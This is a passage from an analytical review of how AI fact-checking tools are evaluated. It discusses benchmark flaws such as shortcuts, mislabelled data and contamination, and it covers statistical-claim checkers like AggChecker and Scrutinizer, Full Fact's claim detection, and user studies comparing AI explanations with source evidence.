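AIC CTU won a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC, and SANCTUARY came second. SANCTUARY was also the best system on SciFact by a wide margin, but on ClimateCheck it did slightly worse than random guessing. Informal wording is probably much of the reason. A post like "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast" shares hardly any words with the abstract that supports it, so a system may retrieve the wrong abstract or misjudge the right one.

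Even on a single dataset, the ranking of systems can depend on the measure. On AVeriTeC, AIC CTU scored 0.54 and SANCTUARY 0.22 on the competition's official measure, which takes into account how well the retrieved evidence matches the reference evidence. But SANCTUARY's verdicts were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for AIC CTU. A fact-checker looking for sources and a reader who wants only a verdict might reasonably choose different systems.

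Usmanova and colleagues also ran a small test with a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It judged 81 per cent correctly from the claim alone and 87 per cent with the reference evidence. With passages from a simple keyword search, its accuracy fell to 38 per cent. Some of this fall may come from the model following its instructions, since "not enough information" is a sensible answer to irrelevant passages even when the benchmark counts it as wrong. But a company that tested the model with reference evidence and then sold it with the keyword search would be advertising 87 per cent accuracy for a product that was right on only 38 per cent of the claims.

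### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The second row of the table is for a simple statistical model that is given only the words of the claim, with no evidence to check them against. It still scores almost twice as high as SANCTUARY on ClimateCheck, because it learned from the dataset's training claims which words tend to go with which label. Those patterns don't help someone check a new claim from another source.

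The organisers of SciClaimEval, a task in the Japan-based NTCIR-19 research competitions, tried to prevent this kind of shortcut but accidentally created another. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they took claims word for word from 180 scientific papers. Annotators then altered a copy of the table or figure behind each claim so that it no longer supported the claim. The claim's wording cannot give the answer away because it is the same in both cases. A system had to decide whether each version of the evidence supported the claim. The main score, pair accuracy, is the share of claims for which the system judged both versions correctly.

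However, the teams could see which two versions belonged together, and they knew that only one of them supported the claim. Picking the better of two tables is easier than judging one table alone. Even someone guessing on each version separately would get both right 25 per cent of the time, and guessing which of the two is genuine raises that to 50 per cent.

All six top-ranked teams used the pairing, and the best two reached a pair accuracy of 98.1 per cent. The best team that judged each version on its own reached 73.8 per cent. Teams that reported results both ways scored 8.7 to 25.8 percentage points lower without the pairing. On the development set, a smaller collection for trying out systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 74.4 per cent without it and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.2 per cent. The shortcut also hid which approach was better. With the pairing, the two leading teams scored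 95.7 and 94.3 per cent on that set, but their order reversed without it, at 74.4 and 82.7 per cent.

The lower figures make the systems look less accurate than they are, because pair accuracy gives credit only when both versions in a pair are judged correctly. The team with 73.8 per cent judged 86.5 per cent of the individual versions correctly, and the chance of getting two right at that rate is about 75 per cent (0.865 × 0.865). Even so, a reviewer checking one paper and one table would get a wrong answer from that system about one time in seven, while the top leaderboard score implies one in fifty. Ho and colleagues call the pairing a shortcoming of their design and plan to remove it from the next edition.

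### Wrong labels

Benchmarks sometimes count a tool's correct answer as an error because the reference label is wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, gathered 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and had four language models judge them. Where a model disagreed with the label and other models found its reasoning sound, the researchers checked the example themselves. Of the 344 they inspected, 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. The answer to one ambiguous example depended on whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. The mislabelled and ambiguous examples make up about 16 per cent of the collection. The share in the full benchmarks could be quite different, because Seo and colleagues had already filtered out many unclear statements and balanced the labels.

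After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second place to fifth out of nine. Three larger general-purpose models moved up one place each. The method may favour that result, because it could detect a wrong label only if at least one large language model disagreed with it. Any mistakes that such models share with the annotators therefore stayed in. Seo and colleagues left the four judging models out of the ranking, but it still included models closely related to some of them.

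Wrong labels can distort a study of users even more. Suppose that a tool is actually right on 95 per cent of true-or-false claims, and that 6.7 per cent of the labels are wrong, as in this collection, independently of the tool's mistakes. In 1,000 claims, the tool will disagree with the label about 110 times. The tool will be wrong in about 47 of these cases and the label in about 64, so more than half of the tool's apparent mistakes are mistakes in the labels. Participants who follow the tool when the label is wrong are right, but the study will count them as over-reliant. The share of apparent mistakes caused by wrong labels grows as tools improve, so researchers who take claims from a benchmark should at least recheck the ones on which the tool and the label disagree.

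### Claims the model has already seen

Benchmark scores also become less reliable over time, because AI companies train language models on text from the public web, which includes many of the fact-checks that benchmarks draw on. A model may therefore reproduce a verdict from its training data instead of working it out. This could be one reason Opus 4.8 did so well on AVeriTeC without being given any evidence.

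A dynamic benchmark keeps adding new claims, so developers can test a model on claims that appeared after its training data ends. For the VeriTaS benchmark, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (*VERITAS*, 2026) collect 1,000 claims for each quarter, many with images or videos, and they have committed to continue until at least the end of 2028. The benchmark has 25,000 claims so far, based on the work of 104 fact-checking organisations in 54 languages.

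VeriTaS also penalizes some mistakes more than others. Each claim has a reference score from −1 (false or misleading) to 1 (sound). The tool scores the claim on the same scale, and the benchmark averages the squared differences. Rating a completely false claim as completely sound gives a squared difference of 4, while answering "can't tell" gives 1. Ordinary accuracy would count both answers as wrong.

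Without web search, the models' average error rose from roughly 0.6 on claims that predate the end of their training data to more than 0.8 on later ones. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. Later claims more often include video, which is harder to check, but the error also rose on text-only claims. A benchmark of older claims would have made these models look much better than they were on new ones.

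Web search recovers much of the loss. On claims from the first quarter of 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error of the models tested, at 0.45 without search and 0.18 with it. When Rothermel and colleagues sorted the scores into three verdicts, the model with search was right 90 per cent of the time. Their rules exclude sources published after the claim, so the model could not look up the later fact-check.

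Fact-checkers rarely publish articles about claims that turn out to be true, so about half of the VeriTaS benchmark consists of false claims that language models have rewritten to be correct. Rothermel and colleagues found no sign that the tested models did better on these claims, but a developer could train a tool to recognise their style. VeriTaS also scores only the verdict, not the evidence that a user would see.

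### When the evidence includes the answer

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models chose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without outside sources, the standard models scored a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Versions that reason at length before answering scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with it and almost never cited a source.

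The researchers then gave the models short summaries of PolitiFact articles that a search program had picked for their similarity to the claim. Macro-F1 rose by 233 per cent on average, and the best model reached 0.90. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary for general readers from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, attributes this gain to high-quality evidence.

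The score of 0.90 does not show how well a model would judge a new claim from good sources. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the collection included the article on the claim being tested. With six summaries per claim, the matching one was among them 98 per cent of the time, so a model could get most of the way to 0.90 by finding it and copying its last line. This is useful, since fact-checkers do search for earlier checks of the same claim. Testing how well a model judges new claims would require taking the verdicts out of the summaries or leaving out the matching article.

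The low scores without curated evidence are also dated. The newest of the 15 models is from March 2025, and the 2026 models in VeriTaS do far better with search, though on a coarser scale. Using six ratings makes the test hard, because confusing "False" with "Pants on Fire" counts as a full error even though both mean the claim should not be believed. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how the models' answers affect people's beliefs, trust or sharing.

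### What no dataset can contain

Benchmark scores do not measure how often users accept a tool's correct verdicts or catch its wrong ones, because no user takes part in the test. A better dataset would not change that. Its makers could fix nearly all the problems described so far by taking claims from real users, rechecking the labels, removing cues that let a tool guess the verdict without checking the evidence, and continuing to add new material. The scores would then be an excellent estimate of how accurate the tool is on its own.

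Benchmark makers also can't solve this by recording people's answers once and storing them with the claims. They can reuse a reference label because the right answer to a claim doesn't depend on the tool being tested, but people's answers may change with each new version of a tool.

In SciClaimEval, one of the two teams that scored 98.1 per cent had people review some of the system's answers, so its score measures the combined work of people and software. The score does not show how much the reviewers contributed or whether they overturned any correct answers. Similarly, a figure for how often a chatbot such as Grok agrees with professional fact-checkers does not show what readers do with the chatbot's replies.

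Benchmarks are still the best way to find out which part of a tool is failing. When Usmanova and colleagues gave two Llama models the reference evidence instead of passages from a keyword search, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. From that result, a developer can tell that retrieval needs work first, without recruiting any participants. Benchmarks can also screen out weak tools before anyone is paid to try them. Usmanova and colleagues suggest distrusting any system that does not beat simple word statistics by more than five accuracy points on its own dataset.

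In some uses, the tool's accuracy on its own is nearly all that matters. AI companies use small verification models to score huge numbers of chatbot answers during training, and no person reads most of the verdicts. A benchmark with similar claims and accurate labels comes close to testing the model on that job.

Benchmarks can also supply material for experiments with people. A tool that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would make about 1,250 mistakes on a collection the size of VeriTaS. Researchers could recheck the labels and then use those mistakes to measure how often users catch them.

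## Tools for statistical claims and for newsrooms

The largest measured time savings come from tools that check the numbers in a text against a database. Users can see which calculation the tool made and judge whether it was the right one. Fact-checking organisations also say that software saves them time, but hardly anyone has timed their work.

### AggChecker

*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) describes AggChecker, which works like a spell checker for statistics. The user supplies an article and the data behind it, and the tool marks numbers that do not seem to match.

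One example is an article about suspensions in American football. It says that of four earlier lifetime bans, three were for repeated substance abuse and one was for gambling. To check the gambling figure, the tool has to turn it into a database query such as "count the lifetime bans for gambling". This is hard because the phrase "lifetime ban" does not appear in the data. Instead, the column for the number of games suspended contains "indef" for these players.

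AggChecker collects keywords from the sentence, the one before it, the start of the paragraph and the headlines. It compares them with the names and entries in the database and combines the best matches into candidate queries. Then it runs the candidates, typically tens of thousands for one newspaper article. A candidate ranks higher if its result equals the number in the text, since most published figures are correct. It also ranks higher if it resembles the likely queries for other claims in the article. Here, 11 of the 13 claims involve the column for games, and counting the "indef" entries for gambling gives one, the number in the article. The right query therefore ranks first, even though nothing in the software links "lifetime" to "indef".

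If none of the likely queries gives the number in the text, AggChecker marks the claim as probably wrong. The user can hover over any claim to read the top query in plain words, then confirm it, pick another from a list or build a new one. This step matters because a wrong number can match the result of an unrelated query by coincidence. The football article said there were three bans for repeated substance abuse, but the data had four. Its author said the data had changed after publication and the text should have changed too.

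For the user study, Jo and colleagues recruited eight people, seven of them computer science majors, and gave them a six-minute tutorial. The participants checked six articles once each, alternating between AggChecker and writing their own queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. They had 20 minutes for each of the two long articles and five minutes for each of the four short ones.

People correctly verified about six times as many claims per minute with AggChecker as with SQL. In 83 per cent of cases they chose one of the tool's top five queries, which took at most two clicks. They found all of the erroneous claims with AggChecker and 30 per cent with SQL. But the six articles contained only three erroneous claims, so with eight participants these two percentages together rest on at most 24 judgements. Someone who ran out of time before reaching an error presumably missed it,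 so the 30 per cent may reflect slow work more than poor judgement.

The sixfold gain is also relative to SQL, which few editors would use to check an article. Jo and colleagues therefore ran a second study with online crowd workers, who used either AggChecker or a spreadsheet. They asked 50 people per tool to check a whole article for 25 cents, but only 19 and 13 responded, respectively. They then doubled the pay and cut the task to two sentences about a very small dataset, and all 100 workers finished.

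| | Errors found (recall) | Flagged claims that were wrong (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight participants, AggChecker | 100% | 91.4% |
| Eight participants, SQL | 30.0% | 56.7% |
| Crowd workers, whole article, AggChecker | 56% | 53% |
| Crowd workers, whole article, spreadsheet | 0% | 0% |
| Crowd workers, two sentences, AggChecker | 86% | 96% |
| Crowd workers, two sentences, spreadsheet | 42% | 95% |
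| AggChecker alone, all 53 test articles | 70.8% | 36.2% |

Jo and colleagues say that crowd workers using AggChecker on the whole article did only slightly worse than the first group. That seems generous, since the crowd workers missed nearly half of the errors and about half of their flags were false alarms. They still did far better than the workers with a spreadsheet, who found no errors.

As the last row shows, a buyer would have learned little from AggChecker's own score. The 53 articles contain 392 claims, of which about 48 are wrong. From the recall and precision, AggChecker must have flagged about 94 claims, 60 of which were actually correct, and missed 14 errors. Its accuracy without a human user was therefore roughly 81 per cent, while a program that called every claim correct would score 88 per cent. Yet people worked well with it, probably because they could dismiss a false alarm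 by reading the query. The articles in the user study may also have been easier than the rest. Across all 392 claims, the right query was among the top five only 68 per cent of the time.

### Scrutinizer

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a yearly report of more than 600 pages on world energy. Its writers start from early estimates, so the data change as they write, and the first round of checking alters up to 40 per cent of the draft's claims. Three experts check every statistical claim, which takes months. Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues (2020) built a tool for this work, *Scrutinizer*, and tested it with IEA staff.

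Scrutinizer learns from earlier checks to predict which table, row, column and formula, such as a yearly growth rate, the checker will need for each new claim. The checker confirms or corrects the table, row and column, and the tool then generates the possible queries and shows the result. If a draft said that global electricity demand grew by 2.5 per cent in 2017, Scrutinizer would find no matching query and suggest 3 per cent instead. Some claims still need human judgement. If a draft says that oil demand "scarcely grows" after 2025, the tool computes an average change of 0.012 million barrels a day each year, and the checker decides whether "scarcely" is fair.

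Karagiannis and colleagues randomly assigned three experts to work as usual, with spreadsheets and databases, and four to use Scrutinizer. The researchers took 43 claims from the previous report and inserted errors into a quarter of them. The experts trained on three claims, then had 20 minutes to check as many of the other 40 as they could. Experts averaged seven claims without Scrutinizer (about 171 seconds each) and 23 with it (about 52 seconds each).

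Individual checkers using the tool made a few mistakes, always by marking a correct claim as wrong. Karagiannis and colleagues give no percentage and mention no such mistakes in the manual group. The majority verdict of any three checkers was right every time in both groups. For the manual group, this perfect score is based on very few claims, since each checker completed only seven on average.

False alarms are the less harmful mistake here, because a colleague will recheck the claim before anyone changes the report. But the 20-minute clock did not record the time this recheck takes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) distinguishes the time recorded on one task from the time saved over the whole workflow, up to the point where someone uses the result. By the second measure, the saving at the IEA would be somewhat smaller than the threefold gain in speed suggests.

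The test was also easier for the tool than a new report would be. Karagiannis and colleagues had trained Scrutinizer on all the annotated claims, including those in the study, and they chose claims that used the ten most common formulas. They also simulated a harder case, in which the tool starts with no earlier checks and learns as three checkers work through a whole report. The estimated time fell from 4.1 weeks to 1.7. The simulation involved no real people, though, and used checking times from the 20-minute study.

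### Why checking numbers suits assistance

Writing a database query can take several minutes, but reading one and deciding whether it fits the sentence may take only a few seconds. The user only has to judge that fit, because the calculation itself is not in doubt. In the formula for assisted accuracy, b can be high because many of the tool's mistakes, such as counting the wrong column or comparing the wrong years, are visible on the screen. Users have no such quick way to check a written explanation of a political claim.

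The advantage depends on having the right data and on the claim being one that calculation can check. Both tools check only whether a text agrees with a database, which may be wrong. They would also have been little help in choosing the starting date for the jobs claim that PolitiFact checked.

*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, August 2026) examines how people handle claims of both kinds. The researchers built a browser extension that places four tools beside an article. Two use AI: an automatic verdict and a chatbot. The other two let readers search the data table or draw their own charts without AI. Twenty-two people with university degrees used the extension to check an article about films. The researchers had written the article and included six test claims, of which three were correct, two were misleading and one could not be settled from the data.

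Participants used 3.7 of the four tools on average. They drew charts for 67 per cent of the claims they investigated and asked for an automatic verdict on 58 per cent. They opened the chart builder 55 times after seeing the automatic verdict, often to check it. They rated their workload as moderate, at 3.1 out of 7. One participant stopped using the automatic checker after a single wrong verdict. Another avoided charts because they found them too demanding, leaving only the AI tools.

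For 79 verdicts on the six test claims, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues could compare the participant's answer and the automatic verdict with their own label:

| Researchers' label | Verdicts | Automatic checker right | Participants right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Unverifiable | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 79 | 56 (71%) | 60 (76%) |

Everyone had all four tools, so there is no unaided accuracy to compare with, and the last row does not show that working with the tool raised accuracy by five points. Participants chose which claims to check, thought aloud as they worked, and knew that the researchers were not judging their speed or correctness. The difference between 71 and 76 per cent is four verdicts out of 79, and all 79 concern the same six claims.

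The study is more useful for showing where recomputing a number does not help. Most of the errors came from one misleading claim. Its premise, that dramas have the highest average rating, was correct, but its conclusion, that audiences everywhere prefer serious stories, did not follow. A chart of the ratings would confirm the premise and make the conclusion look better supported than it is. Participants were nearly as confident when they called a claim misleading (6.3 out of 7) as when they called it verified (6.6). The automatic checker ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and a current model might well catch the faulty inference.

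### Claim detection at Full Fact

Newsroom tools often help at an earlier stage, by finding claims worth checking. Full Fact developed a detector to do this with university researchers, and *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) reports how it performed in live use. The detector processes television subtitles as they arrive and bolds sentences that contain a checkable claim. Fact-checkers watching the transcript can highlight in yellow any claim that interests them.

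On the benchmark of 5,571 sentences labelled by volunteers and staff, the detector had a precision of 88 per cent, a recall of 80 per cent and an F1 of 0.83. In four live sessions, it detected every claim that the fact-checkers highlighted. This suggests that the claims it misses are mostly ones that professionals don't care about, which the benchmark could not have shown. But the fact-checkers could see the bold text while they worked, so it may have drawn their attention to some sentences and away from others. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues also do not report how many claims the fact-checkers highlighted.

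They could not measure precision in live use, because a bolded sentence that nobody highlights could be either a false alarm or a checkable claim that the fact-checker found uninteresting.

Full Fact reported, without timing anyone, that the detector saved time because staff could skim the bold sentences instead of reading everything. Designated staff still watched the whole programme or read the full transcript, in case the detector missed something. Fact-checkers also began to skim transcripts outside their own subjects, which they had not had time to do before. A study that recorded only minutes per claim would miss this wider coverage, since these people may have spent just as long at work.

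### What fact-checkers ask for

Six of the ten fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed in 2024 used AI tools to find claims and were generally positive about them. Few had wondered how the tools worked. One Nigerian journalist had worked out from experience that Full Fact's detector tended to pick sentences with figures or words like "highest" and "lowest". A rough idea like this can help a user guess what the tool will miss.

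The interviews also reveal obstacles that would not show up in an experiment in one language with free software. The same journalist's organisation could not afford the paid features of some live-debate tools, and he said that most AI tools could not understand his accent, but a colleague in Argentina praised a local transcription tool. Seven of the ten participants wanted to know where a system came from, especially what data it was trained on, so that they could judge when to rely on it. A technical paper did not help one participant, who was fairly technical for a journalist but could not understand the 20-page article on deep learning.

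Some organisations publish a verdict of a sentence or two, instead of a label such as "false", so that they can specify which part of a claim is wrong. If a tool returns only a label, they still have to specify that part themselves.

Most experiments have one person judge a claim alone, but fact-checking organisations seldom work that way. At one Polish organisation, the whole team has to agree before an article appears. An American journalist recalled repeating the fact-check for each new draft of a story, about seven times in all. She said that if an AI tool gave her sources, she would still open each one to check that it supported the tool's answer. These habits should catch many of a tool's mistakes, but they also limit the time it can save, because its answers go through the same review as work done without the tool.

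### Correcting the tool's reasoning

In *CO-FACTCHECKER*, Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) try to let professional fact-checkers correct a tool's reasoning as well as its verdict. Their tool, Co-FactChecker, uses a language model that retrieves evidence and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The fact-checker comments on the reasoning, for instance by pointing out that a source is fake. Co-FactChecker then deletes or rewrites the faulty step, and the model continues from the corrected text. In an ordinary chat, the model would add a reply and the faulty step would remain above it.

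Two professional fact-checkers and three researchers tried both methods on a collection of 14 claims, giving three rounds of feedback with each. They preferred Co-FactChecker overall and found it took less effort. One participant found chat easier to use, and another saw the tool misread a comment and edit its reasoning in a way that was hard to undo. Participants also complained that the model often did not detect when there was too little evidence to support a verdict. They rated this kind of collaboration 3.3 out of 5 for its usefulness in speeding up professional work. Sahnan and colleagues did not measure the participants' accuracy or how long they took.

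The accuracy figures for Co-FactChecker come from a separate simulation in which a language model played the expert. On 987 claims from fact-checking websites, F1 rose from 0.17 for the model working alone to 0.28 with the simulated expert's feedback. Ordinary chat with the same simulated expert reached 0.24, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. More importantly, the simulated expert could read the published fact-check of each claim, which a fact-checker working on a new claim cannot do. The gain therefore measures how well the system uses hints from someone who already knows the answer.

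### Time saved at fact-checking organisations

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have timed fact-checkers at their own organisation with and without a tool. The IEA experiment comes closest, but its participants were energy experts checking their employer's report.

The best recent evidence comes from surveys. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) describes a trial in which more than 25 organisations used its tools in Arabic. Fifteen of them completed surveys before and after the trial. Thirteen said the tools made their work significantly faster, and 13 said they could monitor more media outlets. Seven said they could now check speeches live, which they could not do before.

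The survey answers about time come closest to a measurement, but they are weak evidence that the tools save time. Before the trial, one organisation said its media monitoring usually took less than an hour a day. Afterwards, eight said they could extract claims in under an hour. Extracting claims from a speech is only part of a day's monitoring, so the two answers may describe different amounts of work. There was no comparison group, and the organisations that did not complete both surveys may have found the tools less useful. Full Fact also makes the tools and is looking for money to restore them. Still, being able to check a speech live is a fairly concrete change, which an organisation is less likely to misjudge than how many minutes it has saved.

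Other accounts give less detail. In a text published by the Florida journalism institute Poynter (2024), the Argentine organisation Chequeado says its Chequeabot has saved "hundreds of hours" for its own team and seven others, but does not explain how it arrived at the figure. The Online News Association's *Case Study* of an experimental fact-checking tool at the German magazine *Der Spiegel* mentions only potential efficiency.

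Cuartielles (2026) interviewed representatives of 20 fact-checking organisations in southern Europe and found that they used AI mainly to gather material, monitor media and detect claims. Any time saved is therefore likely to come mostly before someone starts to check a claim. An organisation could easily measure this by choosing at random which broadcasts its staff monitor with the tool, and logging how long they take and which claims they find. The Arab organisations lost access to Full Fact's tools in 2025, when Google cut its funding, and the head of the network that had organised the trial said staff had gone back to slow manual work. Full Fact has not published figures on how much longer that work now takes.

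## Explanations compared with evidence

Few claims come with a database query that a user can check at a glance. For other claims, a tool can either give people evidence to read and weigh themselves or explain what the evidence shows. People work much faster with explanations, but in several experiments they also missed more of the tool's mistakes. The size of that effect depended on what else they could see and what they had to decide.

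### Letting users correct the tool

*Believe it or not* (Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues, 2018) tested an interface that lets users change how the tool reaches its verdict. For each claim, the tool finds news articles and puts two sliders beside each headline, one for whether the article supports or denies the claim and one for the reputation of its source. The tool sets the sliders itself and combines them into a verdict with a confidence figure. A user who thinks it has misclassified a headline can move the slider, and the verdict changes at once. The tool was correct on about 70 per cent of both headlines and claims.

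In the first experiment, 113 crowd workers rated five claims on a five-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". All of them saw headlines and sources, and about half also saw the tool's reading of each article, but nobody could move the sliders. The researchers had picked the claims at random. The tool misread about 80 per cent of the articles on one, a false claim that the golfer Tiger Woods had failed a drug test, and about 90 per cent of those on another, a false report of Ebola in Kansas City. Many articles in the tool's training data mentioned Woods and supported an unrelated claim, so it had probably learned to treat his name as a sign of support.

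The more wrong readings the tool showed people, the further their ratings were from the truth. Correct readings helped, but by less, and that effect could be due to chance. Wrong readings still made ratings less accurate after people had also seen the overall verdict. But nearly all the wrong readings concerned just two claims, and other kinds of mistake might be easier to spot.

In the second experiment, 58 of 109 people could move the sliders. Participants won or lost up to 20 points per claim, depending on how confident they said they were. On the three claims where the tool did worst, people with sliders scored higher on average. On the two claims the tool got right, some of them seem to have persuaded themselves to reject a correct verdict. Over all five claims, people with sliders scored an average of 1.7 points more per claim, a difference that could be due to chance. Within that group,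 people who moved the sliders did no better than those who did not. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that working with the sliders on one claim taught people to question the tool on the next.

The points are also an imperfect measure of accuracy because they depend on boldness as well as judgement. Anyone who thinks a verdict is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong does best by claiming full confidence.

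### Ten passages or one paragraph

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with evidence directly. The study gave 80 crowd workers 20 claims each, 10 true and 10 false, from a pool of 200. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset whose writers used Wikipedia to write claims meant to fool other people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Checking each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

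There were five groups of 16 people. The first saw only the claim. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by a search program. The third saw a short explanation, including a verdict, that ChatGPT (then running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5) wrote after receiving the same ten paragraphs. The fourth saw two opposing ChatGPT arguments, and the fifth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation.

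With only the claim, people were right 59 per cent of the time, not far above guessing. Accuracy was 73 per cent with the passages and 74 per cent with the explanation. The passages took 2.53 minutes per claim and the explanation 1.01. In correct verdicts per minute, that is:

passages: 0.73 / 2.53 ≈ 0.29

explanation: 0.74 / 1.01 ≈ 0.73

People reading explanations would therefore reach about 44 correct verdicts and 15 wrong ones an hour, compared with 17 correct and 6 wrong for people reading passages. The error rate is almost the same either way, so for a fixed list of claims, explanations only save time.

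However, the errors fell on different claims. ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78 per cent of the 200 claims, and Si and colleagues split everyone's answers by whether ChatGPT had been right. The last column of this table gives assisted accuracy, calculated from their figures using the formula with p = 0.78. For the explanation, this gives 0.78 × 0.87 + 0.22 × 0.35 ≈ 0.756.

| What people saw | Right when ChatGPT was right (a) | Right when ChatGPT was wrong (b) | Accuracy from the formula |
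|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 58.4% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% | 73.5% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 75.6% |
| Two opposing arguments | 73% | 56% | 69.3% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 77.3% |

(The formula's results differ a little from the measured 59, 73 and 74 per cent, probably because each participant saw a different sample of the claims.)

Out of every 100 claims, people who saw the explanation judged about six more of those ChatGPT got right correctly than people who saw the passages, and about four fewer of those it got wrong. If people had behaved the same way with a tool that was right less than about 70 per cent of the time, they would have been more accurate with the passages. ChatGPT fell below that level without the Wikipedia paragraphs, scoring 59.5 per cent.

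People with the explanation were also less accurate than ChatGPT. In every 100 claims, they caught about eight of its 22 mistakes but overturned ten of its 78 correct verdicts. Many who wrongly overruled it were relying on memory or guessing. One participant rejected a correct verdict about the music room at the former Alcatraz prison because of something they thought they remembered from a tour.

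### Why people believed wrong explanations

The claims that ChatGPT got wrong were also hard for people. Without help, they were right on 49 per cent of them, about the same as guessing. With ChatGPT's explanation, they did worse than guessing. Many told the researchers that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they accepted it because they knew nothing about the subject. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that the wrong ones rarely prompted them to check more carefully.

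When they did catch a mistake, the most common reason, in 41 per cent of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT judged it false, but its explanation gave the same two places. A reader who has only the explanation can find only the errors that are visible in it, and newer models presumably make fewer of those. People who also had the passages mostly caught mistakes by checking the passages.

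Each group had only 16 people, so none of these figures is precise. Based on the published averages and spreads, the one-point difference in accuracy between passages and explanation has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Each person saw only four or five wrong explanations, so the margin for b is about 17 points. The 19-point gap between explanation and passages is slightly larger than that margin, but the 14-point drop below people with no help is within it. Si and colleagues call that drop significant, but their p-values match one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach.

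The unaided group had no evidence at all, so the 15-point gain from the explanation measures improvement over memory and guesswork. The group with passages was closer to people using a search engine, but its members could not type a new query or leave Wikipedia. Ten paragraphs come to almost 1,900 words, far more than most people can read in two and a half minutes, so they must have skimmed, with some help from highlighted keywords. A shorter selection might have narrowed the difference in time. For nearly one claim in five, the paragraphs lacked part of the evidence needed to settle it.

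### Arguing both sides

Si and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a contrastive explanation, which showed people two ChatGPT paragraphs side by side, one on why the claim was true and the other on why it was false. Accuracy rose from 35 to 56 per cent on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87 to 73 per cent on claims where it was right. The ordinary explanation was right three and a half times as often as it was wrong, so by the formula, contrastive explanations leave people about six points less accurate than ordinary ones do, and about four points less accurate than the passages do.

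One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in the sport's history for games won, when he was fifth. ChatGPT's paragraph in favour of the claim repeated the error, and its paragraph against gave the correct rank. Both sounded equally sure, and nothing on the screen showed which was right. In 42 per cent of their comments, people said they had sided with the stronger argument. In another 27 per cent, both paragraphs gave the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue the side it was assigned, so people could still tell the tool's verdict.

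The other remedy was to show the passages and the explanation together. People were right on 87 per cent of the claims when ChatGPT was right, the same as with the explanation alone. When it was wrong, they were right on 43 per cent, up from 35, though that increase could be due to chance. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than with the passages alone. If the measured difference is real, adding the passages to the explanation prevents about 1.8 errors per 100 claims and takes an extra 170 minutes, or roughly an hour and a half for each error avoided. That would be reasonable for a newspaper about to accuse someone of fraud, but far too long for someone reading about Neptune out of curiosity.

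People who saw passages were also more confident than those who saw only ChatGPT's text, both when they were right and when they were wrong. Having the source on the screen may make people feel that they have checked it.

### Planted errors

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with more people. Their 162 participants checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three popular science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had replaced about 30 per cent of these answers with plausible wrong ones. A third of participants had the full article, a third had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation by a language model.

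The last two rows show how people handled right and wrong answers separately. They are calculated from accuracy, the share of answers that people accepted, and the fact that 70 per cent of the answers were right.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
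| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be chance. The difference in catching wrong answers could not, and it is enormous.

However, Irons and colleagues had instructed the language model to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a second AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, but participants mostly read a defence that they believed was an independent check. A tool free to disagree would probably have done much less harm. The experiment is a better guide to what happens when someone asks a chatbot to defend its own answer.

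People given the three paragraphs rejected more correct answers, perhaps because they rejected anything the paragraphs did not fully confirm. For short answers such as a place name, all three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, the full article gave the best results, since three paragraphs are unlikely to contain everything a summary draws on.

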